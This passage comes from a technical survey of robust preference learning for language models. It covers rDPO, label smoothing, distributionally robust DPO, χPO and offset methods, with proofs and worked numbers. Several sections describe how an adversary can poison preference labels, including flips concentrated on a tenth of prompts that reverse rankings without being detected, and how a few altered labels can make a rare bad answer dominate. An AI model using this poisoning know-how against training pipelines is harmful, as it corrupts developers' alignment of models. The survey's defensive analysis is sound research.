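Under the reversed rewards, swapping in the first round and letting A go in the second is an equilibrium. Under the true rewards, each robot would gain 1 by refusing the first swap, so this policy has a gap of 2. Unilateral coverage holds because the data cover the equilibrium in which A goes both times and all deviations from it. Swaps are also common in both rounds, so the bonus for poorly covered transitions need not rule the policy out. The ascent starts at a random point of Θ, and the algorithm can plan for the wrong rewards.

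A search that requires more computation repairs the argument, provided the value estimates are valid for all candidate policies. For each policy, the learner computes the largest estimated gap over all rewards in Θ, and it returns the policy with the smallest such gap. The largest estimated gap for π\* is of order n√ε, and the returned policy's is no larger. Since the true rewards belong to Θ, the returned policy's true gap is also of order n√ε.

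### Computing a correlated equilibrium

Both Nash methods evaluate every joint policy, which is impossible in practice. Even if the rewards are known exactly, there is no known efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in general games. One source of difficulty is that the agents must randomise independently. The corridor has two equilibria in which the robots don't randomise, but choosing between these with equal probability gives the traffic light, which independent robots cannot reproduce. By contrast, in a one-shot game any mixture of coarse correlated equilibria is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and agents can approach one by playing repeatedly.

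Nika and colleagues therefore fix the estimated rewards, work backwards through the steps, and treat the choice at each state as a one-shot game. The agents play this game T times in simulation using an algorithm called Optimistic Hedge. After each round, every agent multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of that action's payoff against the others' current strategies, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Each agent also uses the latest payoffs as a forecast for the next round. A shared signal then picks one of the T rounds at random, and all agents use their strategies from that round.

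An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over the T rounds with its best fixed action. An agent can gain at most its regret divided by T by ignoring the signal. Regret grows like √T for ordinary Hedge, but earlier work that Nika and colleagues cite shows that it grows only like n log⁴T for Optimistic Hedge. Using Optimistic Hedge therefore adds a term of order Hn²/T to the bound on the equilibrium gap. With ten agents and ten steps, this term falls to 0.01 after 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

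The printed pseudocode does not implement this procedure. It leaves out the forecast and computes the payoffs once, from an initial policy, instead of updating them as the other agents change. If each robot assumes that the other goes half the time, going earns 1 and waiting earns 0.5. Both robots would learn to go, and they would block each other.

The stated running time is quasi-polynomial because it contains the term (nd)^log(1/ε), whose exponent grows slowly as ε shrinks. For ten agents and twenty features, this term is about 40 billion at ε = 0.01 and about 10²¹ at ε = 0.0001. The term does not depend on T or the number of actions, so it does not come from Optimistic Hedge. The robust covariance estimate in the reward fit is a more likely source.

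The theorem's claimed bound on the correlated-equilibrium gap under unilateral coverage is also of order n√ε, but its proof has the same problem with the difference between fitted and true rewards. The repair described above would again require a search over all policies, so it is not available here. The problem should not arise under uniform coverage, because the fitted rewards are then accurate for every policy. Combining the first method's reward estimates with a corrected Optimistic Hedge should give a gap of order nε^(1−o(1)) plus the term in T.

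### What the result implies for one agent

Nika and colleagues describe their setting as a generalisation of the single-agent one and compare their √ε rate with that of Mandal and colleagues, but the coverage conditions differ. A single agent has no others to hold fixed, so every policy is a unilateral deviation. Unilateral coverage therefore requires a bounded α for all policies, whereas Mandal and colleagues require it only for the target policy.

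The stronger condition makes the problem much easier because all rewards in Θ give nearly the same difference in value between each policy and the reference. The learner can therefore plan once with the fitted reward and needs no pessimism over Θ. It remains open whether an efficient method can reach √ε from preference data when α is bounded only for the target policy.

Nika and colleagues also leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate without uniform coverage. The earlier example of a thinly covered feature indicates that it is when α is bounded only for the target policy, and a variant of the noisy-robot example indicates the same when α is bounded for all policies. Suppose a run enters a rare room with probability ε/2, where the robot must add or remove one unit of noise. Elsewhere the robot may add √ε units, but it never does in the recorded runs. The average squared noise is about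 ε/2 in the data and at most 3ε/2 under any policy, so α stays bounded. Only about an ε share of the pairs include a visit to the rare room, so the adversary can again hide whether customers like or dislike noise. In one of those two cases, the learner loses about √ε/2.

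## Direct preference optimization with randomly flipped labels

All the methods so far fit a reward before they plan. DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so any protection must be part of its loss. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) uses a loss that cancels, on average, the effect of labels flipping independently at a known rate ρ. Its error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the guarantee does not hold against an adversary who chooses which labels to flip.

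### Correcting the loss

For one record, let z be the lead in implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), of the answer that the label marks as better, rightly or wrongly. The DPO loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and with the label reversed it would be ℓ(−z). rDPO replaces it with

ℓ_ρ(z) = [(1 − ρ)·ℓ(z) − ρ·ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ρ).

At ρ = 0.1, the loss as labelled has weight 1.125 and the reversed loss has weight −0.125. At ρ = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2.

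To check that this works, let a be the loss under the clean label and b the loss under its reverse. The learner sees the clean label with probability 1 − ρ and the reversed one with probability ρ, so the average of the rDPO loss is

(1 − ρ)·[(1 − ρ)a − ρb]/(1 − 2ρ) + ρ·[(1 − ρ)b − ρa]/(1 − 2ρ).

The terms in b cancel, which leaves [(1 − ρ)² − ρ²]·a/(1 − 2ρ). Since (1 − ρ)² − ρ² = 1 − 2ρ, this equals a, the clean loss. The argument works for any ℓ, so Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to other preference losses and to the reward fit on the two-stage route.

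Practitioners had already tried label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ρ)·ℓ(z) + ρ·ℓ(−z).

The smoothed loss, averaged over random flips, is [(1 − ρ)² + ρ²]·a + 2ρ(1 − ρ)·b, or 0.82a + 0.18b at ρ = 0.1. Smoothing thus has the same effect as raising the flip rate from 10% to 18%. Suppose people prefer one answer 80% of the time, so that 74% of the noisy labels favour it. With unlimited data, plain DPO estimates the preference as 74%, smoothing as 69%, and rDPO as (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80%.

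Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the rDPO loss equals ℓ(z) − ρz/(1 − 2ρ) and the smoothed loss equals ℓ(z) + ρz. In the gradient, rDPO therefore adds ρ/(1 − 2ρ) to the weight of every record, while smoothing subtracts ρ. Suppose clean labels always agree on a pair and the better answer already leads by 3. With 10% of the labels flipped, plain DPO gives weight 0.05 to each correct label and 0.95 to each flipped one. The flipped labels outweigh the correct ones overall, so training reduces the lead. Under rDPO with ρ = 0.1, the weights are 0.17 and 1.08. Each flipped label does slightly more harm, but the correct labels now outweigh the flipped ones by 0.05 on average, exactly as in clean data.

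The term −ρz/(1 − 2ρ) has no lower limit, which can cause trouble in small samples. If 95% of the labels for a comparison agree and ρ = 0.1, the corrected preference is 106%, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows. With only one label per comparison, the observed frequency is always 0% or 100%. This is less of a problem for a policy with few parameters, which averages over many comparisons, and the theorem below also limits the size of the parameters. Neither safeguard applies to a large network that can fit each label separately.

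Another option is to fit the noisy labels directly, with the loss −log[ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(z)]. With enough data, its minimum is at the true preference because the formula describes the noisy labels correctly. This holds even though its average differs from the clean loss, which is Chowdhury and colleagues' objection to it. A single record's loss also cannot exceed log(1/ρ), which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.1. Unlike the rDPO loss, however, this loss is not convex in z.

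### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues concerns log-linear policies, for which π(y | x) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)). It assumes that the learner knows ρ, that θ has length at most B, and that some policy in this class solves the penalised problem exactly. Call its parameters θ\*. The pairs come from the reference policy π₀, which must cover every feature direction. Let Σ̂ be the difference covariance of the recorded pairs. If Σ̂ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

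√((θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ̂ (θ̂ − θ\*)) ≤ Cκ/(β(1 − 2ρ)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/N),

where C is a constant and κ is again the largest slope of σ⁻¹. The suboptimality gap is at most r_max·√(α/2) times this error, where r_max bounds the rewards and α is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) follows from the form of the loss. The correction is linear in z, so it does not change the curvature that identifies θ. But it raises the largest possible weight of a record in the gradient from 1 to (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), and sampling error grows accordingly. To match the accuracy of clean labels, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many records, which is 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4. No method can avoid this increase in general, because when people are evenly split, a noisy label carries exactly (1 − 2ρ)² times as much statistical information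 about the preference as a clean one.

Because rDPO does not use pessimism, it needs a strong coverage assumption in which α covers every policy in the class, whereas the partial-coverage results of Mandal and colleagues require coverage of only the target policy. Chowdhury and colleagues also give a weaker bound, with an extra term of order √α·(d/N)^(1/4), for samples in which Σ̂ is not invertible. The constant κ grows exponentially with βB and is about 57 when βB = 1 and features have length at most 1.

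The printed coverage condition also needs a correction. It measures how much features vary across all prompts and answers together, but the proof needs them to vary between answers to the same prompt, because each label compares two such answers. If π₀ is almost always polite on one kind of prompt and almost always rude on another, politeness varies a lot in the data, but the two answers in a pair rarely differ in it.

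When labels are flipped at random, the share of flipped labels approaches ρ for every kind of prompt as the data grows, so a learner who knows ρ can subtract the effect of the flips, and more data removes the error. An adversary can flip a different share of labels for each kind of prompt, and more data does not reveal those shares.

An incorrect value of ρ also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. If the learner assumes a rate ρ′, it multiplies the distance of each preference from 50% by (1 − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ′). With ρ = 0.1 and ρ′ = 0.2, it estimates a true preference of 80% as 90%, and one of 90% as 103%, which is impossible. The ranking of two answers stays the same if the learner estimates each pair separately.

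Flips may reverse the ranking of two answers if they are more common in one direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate in each direction. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 30% of the votes for the shorter answer are recorded for the longer one, with no errors the other way. Then only 42% of the labels favour the shorter answer, and rDPO cannot raise this share above 50% with any single rate below 1/2. A learner who knows both rates can recover the true share, 0.42/0.7 = 60%.

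### Flips concentrated on a tenth of the prompts

Suppose people prefer the better answer 80% of the time on every prompt, and an adversary reverses 10% of all labels, all on the same tenth of the prompts. The policy can treat these prompts separately from the others.

On the targeted prompts, the share of labels for the better answer falls from 80% to 20%. With ρ = 0.1, rDPO estimates the preference for that answer as (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 12.5%. The better answer's true lead is 1.39, but plain DPO estimates it as −1.39 and rDPO as −1.95, so the correction makes the error larger. On the untouched prompts, where the labels are clean, the correction raises the estimated preference from 80% to 87.5%, which overstates the lead.

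The attack cannot be detected from the overall share of labels that favour the better answer, which is 74%, the same as with random flips at ρ = 0.1. Changing ρ does not help, because the correction always moves a frequency away from 50% and so cannot change which answer the labels favour. For any N, a policy that gives the answer with the higher implicit reward loses 1.39 on each targeted prompt, or about 0.14 on average over all prompts.

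The adversary can bring the targeted prompts from 80% to 50% without using its full budget, by reversing 30% of their labels, or 3% of the dataset. Any further flips reverse the ranking. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study chosen flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, noting that earlier robust versions of DPO mainly address random noise or distribution shift.

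### Rankings without a correction

Symmetric random flips move a preference towards 50% but not past it, so a learner that only has to rank two answers may not need to correct for them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for a family of losses that includes plain DPO.

In their model, prompts belong to two groups. Before any flips, people always prefer one answer in the first group and the other answer in the second. The language model represents each prompt by a vector of d numbers, and the vectors of each group cluster around a direction on a sphere. The angle between the two directions must be large enough. Let c measure how tightly the vectors cluster, relative to d. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as is common when developers fine-tune language models. If

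ρ ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + c)/c)·√(log N/N) ),

then with high probability the share of new comparisons that the policy ranks wrongly is at most of order

exp(−dc²/(5(2 + c))).

With c = 1/8, the exponential is 0.002 at d = 4,096 but 0.47 at d = 512, where the bound says almost nothing.

The flip rate affects only the number of records required, not this error. That number grows at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2ρ)²), with the same dependence on ρ as for rDPO. The first training step shows why. When training starts from the reference policy, every lead is zero and all records have equal weight, so the step follows the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. On average, random flips shorten this difference by the factor 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction. The learner therefore needs enough data to make sampling error small compared with the shortened difference, but it does not need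 to know ρ.

Im and Li do not prove a bound for an adversary, but in a remark they expect a higher risk if one contaminates up to N^a of the labels, with a < 1, because the analysis must then allow for the worst arrangement. This adversary is weaker than one with a fixed share ε, because its share shrinks as N grows. With a = 1/2, it controls 100 labels out of 10,000, but only 1,000 out of a million. Im and Li also suggest that if each record has its own flip probability, the theorem applies with the average probability, since this determines how many flips occur. This can hold only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the records. In the example of the targeted prompts, the average is 0.1, but the ranking is still wrong on a tenth of the prompts.

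### Guarding against a shift within a chosen distance

Distributionally robust DPO makes no assumption about how labels go wrong. The designer chooses a distance D between distributions and a radius η, and the learner minimises the worst average loss within that radius of the data:

min over π of max over P with D(P, P_data) ≤ η of E_P[ℓ].

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose distributionally robust DPO for models whose users have different preferences from the annotators. One version measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move between records and how far. For log-linear policies with bounded parameters, they prove that the learned parameters approach the solution of the worst-case problem at the rate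 N^(−1/4). Their rate for plain DPO is N^(−1/2), and they leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

In this theorem, the parameters approach a compromise between all distributions near the one that generated the data. If an adversary corrupted that distribution, the compromise is centred on the corrupted version. The theorem bounds neither the distance to θ\* nor the suboptimality gap, so it gives a different kind of guarantee from the corruption bounds.

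It also requires uniform coverage under every distribution within the radius, which limits η. In the earlier example of the noisy robot, only 5% of the pairs carry information about noise. Removing them gives a distribution with no such information, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.051. The assumption therefore fails for any radius of 0.051 or more.

This aim differs from resisting forgery most clearly in how it treats records with a high loss. The practical algorithm for the Kullback–Leibler version weights each record in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the record's loss and τ is a constant the designer chooses. Suppose τ = 1 and the better answer of a pair already leads by 3. A forged label that contradicts this lead receives about 20 times the weight of a genuine one that agrees with it. The DPO gradient is already 20 times as large for the forged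 label, so the label's total influence is about 400 times as large. This is sensible if records with a high loss represent a neglected group of users, but harmful if an adversary wrote them. Trimmed maximum likelihood would discard such records.

The practical algorithm for the Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The result that justifies this approximation assumes that the radius shrinks like 1/√N, but an adversary's share of the records stays fixed as N grows. *TPO* (2026) uses separate radii for the mix of user groups and, within each group, for prompts and for preferences, and the practitioner has to choose them all.

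Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that guarding against shifts in prompts and answers makes learning too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows only the preferences to shift. For each pair, let q be the estimated probability that people prefer the first answer, for instance its share of several annotators' votes. The true probability may be any p with

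(p − q)² ≤ η·q(1 − q).

The worst p lies √(ηq(1 − q)) away from q, in the direction that contradicts the policy's current ranking, and is clipped to stay between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues prove that substituting this value gives the exact gradient of the worst-case loss, and that this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty. When p is not clipped, the penalty is √(ηq(1 − q))·|z|, where z is now the lead of the first answer. The penalty discourages a large lead when annotators disagree. These propositions do not bound the suboptimality gap.

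The designer must supply both η and q. Kim and colleagues test values of η between 0.008 and 0.1. If each pair has a single binary label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and the method reduces to plain DPO unless the designer smooths the labels first.

The next table shows the preference that each method infers in the earlier examples, given unlimited data and the ability to fit each kind of prompt separately. The true preference for the better answer is always 80%. For DPO-PRO, q is the observed frequency.

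| Method | Random flips, ρ = 0.1 | Concentrated flips, untouched prompts | Concentrated flips, targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 74% | 80% | 20% |
| Label smoothing, ρ = 0.1 | 69% | 74% | 26% |
| rDPO, ρ = 0.1 | 80% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| DPO-PRO, η = 0.1 | 60% | 67% | 33% |

Label smoothing and DPO-PRO both move the inferred preference towards 50%. This reduces the damage on the targeted prompts but weakens correct preferences everywhere else. DPO-PRO stops at 50% because that is the safest prediction once the allowed range includes it. For the targeted prompts, the range reaches 50% at η = 0.56, well above the values that Kim and colleagues test. At that radius, DPO-PRO also infers 50% on the untouched prompts, so the policy stays at π₀ on both sets of prompts. The range around 20% does not include the true preference of 80% until η reaches 2.25, when it contains every probability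 from 0 to 80%.

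## Direct preference optimization with adversarially altered labels

The variants of DPO described so far either assume random flips or give no bound on the suboptimality gap. A bound against an adversary requires limiting how far the policy follows a wrong implicit reward, and plain DPO can follow it very far. Suppose π₀ gives one rare answer to a prompt with probability 1/10,000, rewards lie between 0 and R = 1, and β = 0.1. The rare answer is worse than the others by 1, but altered labels make it look better by 1. The penalised solution then multiplies its odds by e^10, about 22,000, and the policy gives this answer 69% of the time. Only about one pair in 5,000 contains the rare answer, so the adversary needs to alter very few labels.

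Even with clean data, a few unlucky labels can have the same effect. Guarantees for DPO therefore need all-policy concentrability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) weakens this requirement with χPO, which differs from DPO mainly in its penalty for straying from π₀.

### A stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average probability ratio under a policy,

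C_avg(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

which never exceeds the largest ratio C. It equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, ½E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²], and it determines how reliable a fitted reward is for a given policy. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over pairs of answers from π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fitted reward misjudges the lead of π over π₀ by at most e√C_avg(π).

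Suppose the learner maximises the fitted reward minus β·C_avg(π). Its suboptimality gap is then at most

e√C_avg(π\*) + β·C_avg(π\*) + [e√C_avg(π̂) − β·C_avg(π̂)].

The bracket is at most e²/(4β) for any learned policy π̂. Setting β = e/(2√C_avg(π\*)) makes the whole bound 2e√C_avg(π\*), so the data need to cover only the target policy. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is too weak for this argument because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. For a policy that always gives the rare answer, the error can reach 100e, while the divergence is only 9.2.

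To train the policy directly, the learner also needs a formula that expresses the reward through the policy, as in DPO. For a penalty of the form β·E_π₀[f(π/π₀)], the solution satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x,

provided that f′ has no finite value at zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives f′(u) = log u, up to a constant, which leads to DPO. The χ² divergence gives f′(u) = u − 1, which is finite at zero. The best policy may then give some answers probability zero, and the formula fails for them. Huang and colleagues add the two penalties, which gives the link

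φ(u) = u + log u.

The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and the linear term makes the method pessimistic. χPO replaces DPO's β[log u⁺ − log u⁻] with β[φ(u⁺) − φ(u⁻)], where u⁺ and u⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected answer, and clips the new difference to [−2R, 2R].

With this link, the optimal ratio π/π₀ is at most 1 + R/β, which is 11 in the example, so the policy gives the rare answer only about 0.1% of the time. The same limit applies when the rare answer really is better, so the learner gains almost nothing from it in that case.

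The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the solution of the penalised problem, and that no policy in Π has an implicit reward difference above some V ≥ R. With clean labels and a suitable β, the gap is at most of order

V·e^(2R)·√(C_avg(π\*)·log(|Π|/δ)/N).

For log-linear policies with d features, log|Π| becomes roughly d. The best β depends on C_avg(π\*), which is unknown. Choosing β without it replaces √C_avg with C_avg in the bound. Huang and colleagues give an example in which DPO cannot match χPO at any β, because DPO either relies on bad estimates or stays too close to π₀.

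### A squared loss on probabilities

χPO still uses the logarithmic loss. Zhou and colleagues keep its link and its clipping but minimise the sum of (p − z)² over the records, where p is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the first answer winning, and z is 1 if the label says it won and 0 otherwise. Forecasters know this loss as the Brier score.

A record's weight in the gradient is now 2|p − z|·p(1 − p). A label that contradicts a lead of 3 has weight 0.09, about a third of the weight of a label on an undecided pair. In DPO it has weight 0.95, nearly twice that of an undecided pair. Against a lead of 10, the weight is about 0.0001 instead of nearly 1. But if the policy is confidently wrong, genuine labels that contradict it also have almost no weight. The loss is not convex, so training may get stuck, whereas the theorem assumes the learner finds the exact minimum.

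The squared loss does not change what the learner infers about a comparison that it can fit separately. Both losses are lowest at the observed share of labels, so if an adversary turns 80% into 20% on a tenth of the prompts, this method also infers 20% there. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues excludes such an attack, because it assumes label-only Huber contamination. Their bound on the gap is of order

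e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C_avg(π\*)·(√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + √ε).

The factor e^(2R) comes from converting probabilities into rewards. It is about 7 at R = 1 and 400 at R = 3. Without clipping, it would be e^V. Clipping introduces the factor V/R because, when it takes effect, the clipped difference is off by at least R and the unclipped one by at most 2V.

### From √ε to ε

In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove a better bound for the same algorithm, with ε in place of √ε and the other factors unchanged. Zhou and colleagues had already suspected this was possible.

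To see what changed, let p\* be the true probability that the first answer wins, p̃ the probability after corruption, and p̂ the fitted one. Since p̂ minimises the squared loss on the corrupted labels and p\* was also available,

E[(p̂ − p\*)²] ≤ 2E[(p̃ − p\*)(p̂ − p\*)] + s,

where s is the sampling error. Corruption changes each probability by at most ε. The older proof bounds p̂ − p\* by a constant, so the right-hand side is of order ε + s and the root-mean-square error is of order √ε + √s. But if p̂ − p\* is small on average, the product is smaller still. Writing e_p for the root-mean-square error of p̂,

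e_p² ≤ 2ε·e_p + s, and therefore e_p ≤ 2ε + √s.

Weng and colleagues obtain this improvement from a regression lemma that allows the target function to lie slightly outside the model class. Here the target is the corrupted probabilities p̃, which are always within ε of p\*, and p\* is in the class. At ε = 0.01 with unlimited data, the error bound falls from about 0.14 to 0.02.

No method can achieve a bound of smaller order than ε, because the adversary can again alter the labels so that an option with a small lead appears tied. Weng and colleagues derive the same limit from known results for bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses between a few actions. Their bound is therefore tight in ε, though perhaps not in the coverage and reward factors.

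Their description of the algorithm as needing no knowledge of ε is only partly right. The loss does not contain ε, but the theorem sets β in proportion to the total estimation error, which includes ε. If the learner instead lets β shrink like 1/√N, as it could with clean data, the bound contains a term that grows like √N·ε². In practice, the learner therefore needs to know an upper bound on ε.

### Adversaries who choose their records

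The improvement holds only if corruption changes every probability by at most ε. Under strong contamination, an adversary can change a few probabilities by much more, which makes an error of order √ε unavoidable.

The earlier example of a thinly covered feature also applies to answers. Suppose some rare answers have a total probability of ε/2 under π₀. Their rewards are either all 1 higher than those of the common answers or all 1 lower, and the adversary hides which. If they are higher, a target policy that gives the rare answers with probability √(ε/2) has a C_avg of at most 2, and its expected reward is √(ε/2) higher than that of a policy that gives only common answers. In one of the two cases, the learner loses at least half of that difference, or 0.035 at ε = 0.01. Zhou and colleagues report that the error bound in a separate analysis by Zhou, Wu and Orabona, which covers linear models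 under strong contamination, also has a term proportional to √ε.

For general function classes, Weng and colleagues list stronger adversaries as an open problem. However, a bound of order √ε follows from the clean-data case of their regression lemma, because the squared loss of a record always lies between 0 and 1. Altering εN records changes the total loss of any policy by at most εN. The policy that minimises the corrupted loss is therefore within 2εN of the best policy on the clean dataset. The lemma converts this excess into a mean squared error of order

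ε + log(|Π|/δ)/N

in the probabilities, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. The resulting bound has the same form as the original one of Zhou and colleagues, but holds even if the adversary inspects the data first.

This argument holds whichever part of a record the adversary changes, so it also covers forged prompts and answers. The published theorems do not cover these, since Zhou and colleagues and Weng and colleagues assume that only labels are corrupted, and Huang and colleagues assume clean data. The sharper rate of order ε cannot extend to forged records, because an adversary can concentrate them on one kind of prompt, as in the medication example, and move p̃ there by far more than ε.

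Weng and colleagues also leave open whether the logarithmic loss has any guarantee under Huber corruption, because the loss is unbounded. But χPO clips its reward differences at 2R, which limits the loss on any one record to log(1 + e^(2R)), or about 6 at R = 3. The same counting argument gives an error of order √(Rε) in the probabilities. The squared loss improves the constants, but χPO as Huang and colleagues define it already has some protection against corruption.

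### Random flips before or after the corruption

Some systems use randomised response, in which each person flips their own label with a known probability ρ before submitting it, so that nobody can be sure what they really preferred. For the learner, these flips are the same as the random noise that rDPO corrects. Zhou and colleagues code labels as +1 and −1 and multiply them by c = 1/(1 − 2ρ), which corrects their average. This multiplies the sampling error by c, but the effect on the corruption term depends on whether the adversary alters the labels before or after these random flips.

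| | Corruption, then random flips | Random flips, then corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | √ε | √(cε) |
| Weng and colleagues | ε | cε |

If the adversary acts after the flips, the learner's correction for the flips amplifies the false labels along with the true ones. Suppose people prefer one answer 80% of the time, ρ = 0.4, ε = 0.01, and every corrupted label goes against this answer. If corruption comes first, the answer's share of the labels falls to 79.2%, and correcting for the flips recovers that figure. If the flips come first, they reduce the share to 56%, and corruption lowers it to 55.4%. The correction then gives 77.2%, so the error is 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.8. Weng and colleagues show that the extra factor c is unavoidable.

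When labels are corrupted only by random flips, Chowdhury and colleagues had objected to fitting the noisy labels directly instead of correcting the loss. Weng and colleagues answer this objection by proving that the direct fit, combined with the χPO link, has a gap that shrinks like c/√N. The result holds for general policy classes and requires coverage of the target policy only.

### An offset for every label

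A different approach assumes that most labels are clean and a few are badly wrong. In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues proposed R³M, which gives each record its own unknown offset and fits the offsets together with the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, add pessimism and a length penalty to this idea and call the resulting method DPO-COV. Their model of a label is

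P(o_i = +1) = σ(r(x_i, y_i¹) − r(x_i, y_i⁰) + ξ_i),

where ξ_i is zero for a clean record. Let z_i be the fitted lead of the answer that the label marks as better. The learner minimises the average of

−log σ(z_i + o_i ξ_i) + λ|ξ_i|

over the reward and all offsets. The second term is an L1 penalty, which sets most offsets to exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues added the factor o_i to correct an error in the earlier model. Without it, an offset would raise or lower the probabilities of both labels together. For example, with two equally good answers and an offset of 2, each label would have probability 88%. The correction does not change the fitted reward, because the penalty is the same for positive and negative offsets.

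Each offset has an explicit solution. For λ < 1, let t = log(1/λ − 1). The offset is zero if z_i is at least t, and otherwise it raises the lead to exactly t. Substituting this solution into the loss shows that the method caps each record's weight in the gradient at λ. With λ = 0.2, a forged label that contradicts a lead of 3 has weight 0.2 instead of 0.95. A genuine label that agrees with the lead still has weight 0.05, so the forged label counts four times as much as the genuine one instead of twenty times.

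The cap also reduces the influence of genuine minority opinions. Suppose 80% of clean labels favour an answer, and the learner has unlimited data and can fit this comparison separately. With λ = 0.2, it treats part of the disagreement as error and estimates the preference at 95%. If an adversary flips labels so that only 20% favour the answer, the estimate falls to 5%, further from the true 80% than plain DPO's 20%. Offsets therefore help only if the forged labels conflict with what the model has learned from other records.

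According to Chen and colleagues, R³M's reward estimate provably converges to the true reward. For DPO-COV, they prove error rates that match the best known rates for clean data, with the length penalty included in the measure of error. Such results must restrict the offsets, because an adversary who controls a fixed share ε of the labels can always cause an error of order ε. Either the number of freely altered labels must grow more slowly than N (for example, as √N), or the offsets must be small in total.

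Huber contamination of the labels does not fit this pattern. At ε = 0.05, it can lower a preference from 80% to 76%, which is an offset of −0.23 on every such record rather than a large offset on a few. The size of an offset also matters. Reversing a 95% preference takes an offset of about −6, and guaranteeing a label would take an infinite one. The prompts and answers are clean, as in the theorems of Zhou and colleagues and Weng and colleagues, so only the labels have offsets.

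For its pessimism, DPO-COV adds a multiple η of the best penalised value that any policy can achieve under the fitted reward, measured relative to a baseline policy. Minimising this sum lowers the rewards of answers that the baseline rarely gives. Written in terms of the policy, the extra term is

−βη·E_baseline[log π(y | x)],

which encourages the policy to keep the baseline's answers probable. The length penalty subtracts ω per token from the reward when the policy is optimised, but not when the reward is fitted to the labels. The implicit reward is then β log(π/π₀) + ω|y|, where |y| is the length of the answer. If ω = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, length accounts for a lead of 1, and the policy has to explain only the rest.

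This form of pessimism is weaker than that of χPO. Like the search over rewards by Mandal and colleagues, it swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards, which can change the answer if the set of rewards is not convex. Huang and colleagues show that DPO with the same extra term has no guarantee based on single-policy concentrability unless the policy class satisfies a convexity condition, which language models do not satisfy. DPO-COV reduces to this method when λ ≥ 1, ω = 0 and π₀ is the baseline.

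### Learning without a planner

χPO and its variants are simpler than the methods of Mandal and colleagues. They need one minimisation over policies, with no confidence set and no calls to a robust planner. They also do not require linear rewards, and the bound depends on the size of the policy class only through log|Π|.

The Bradley–Terry model is not essential either. For preferences that may be cyclic, Zhou and colleagues fit a function that predicts which of two answers people prefer, then train a policy against itself to find one that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that data that cover only a single policy are not enough for this goal, so the guarantee needs more coverage.

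However, C_avg uses probability ratios for whole answers, and each of these is the product of the ratios for the answer's tokens. If the average ratio is 1.05 at each of 100 tokens, C_avg is about 130, and the bound grows by a factor of about 11.

The methods also require that transitions not be random, which holds for text because the next state is just the text so far. In the earlier two-door example, transitions are random, so two runs through the same door can end in different rooms. People prefer the run that reaches the good room, but every policy assigns the same action probabilities to both runs, so their implicit rewards are equal. No policy can then fit the labels, and the assumption that Π contains the penalised solution fails.

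## What the guarantees amount to in numbers and in experiments

The table compares the single-agent guarantees of Mandal and colleagues, the multi-agent guarantees of Nika and colleagues, and three results for variants of DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues analyze rDPO, and Zhou and colleagues and Weng and colleagues each analyze χPO with a squared loss. The rates show how the suboptimality gap, or the Nash gap for n agents, depends on ε when data are plentiful and everything else is fixed.

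| Method | What may be corrupted | Coverage | Rate in ε | What the learner must know | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed reward fit, then R-LSVI | Labels and trajectories | Uniform, ξ ≥ 5ε | ε^(1−o(1)) | ε | One planner call |
| Search over rewards, values only | Labels and trajectories | α for rewards and transitions | ε^(1/4) | ε | About H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ planner calls |
| Search over rewards, with average features | Labels and trajectories | α for rewards, ν for transitions | √ε | ε | About 1/(εν) planner calls |
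| Several agents, uniform coverage | All agents' labels and trajectories | Uniform, ξ ≥ 5ε | nε^(1−o(1)) | ε | Search over all joint policies |
| Several agents, unilateral coverage | All agents' labels and trajectories | α for an equilibrium and single deviations from it | n√ε | ε | Search over all joint policies |
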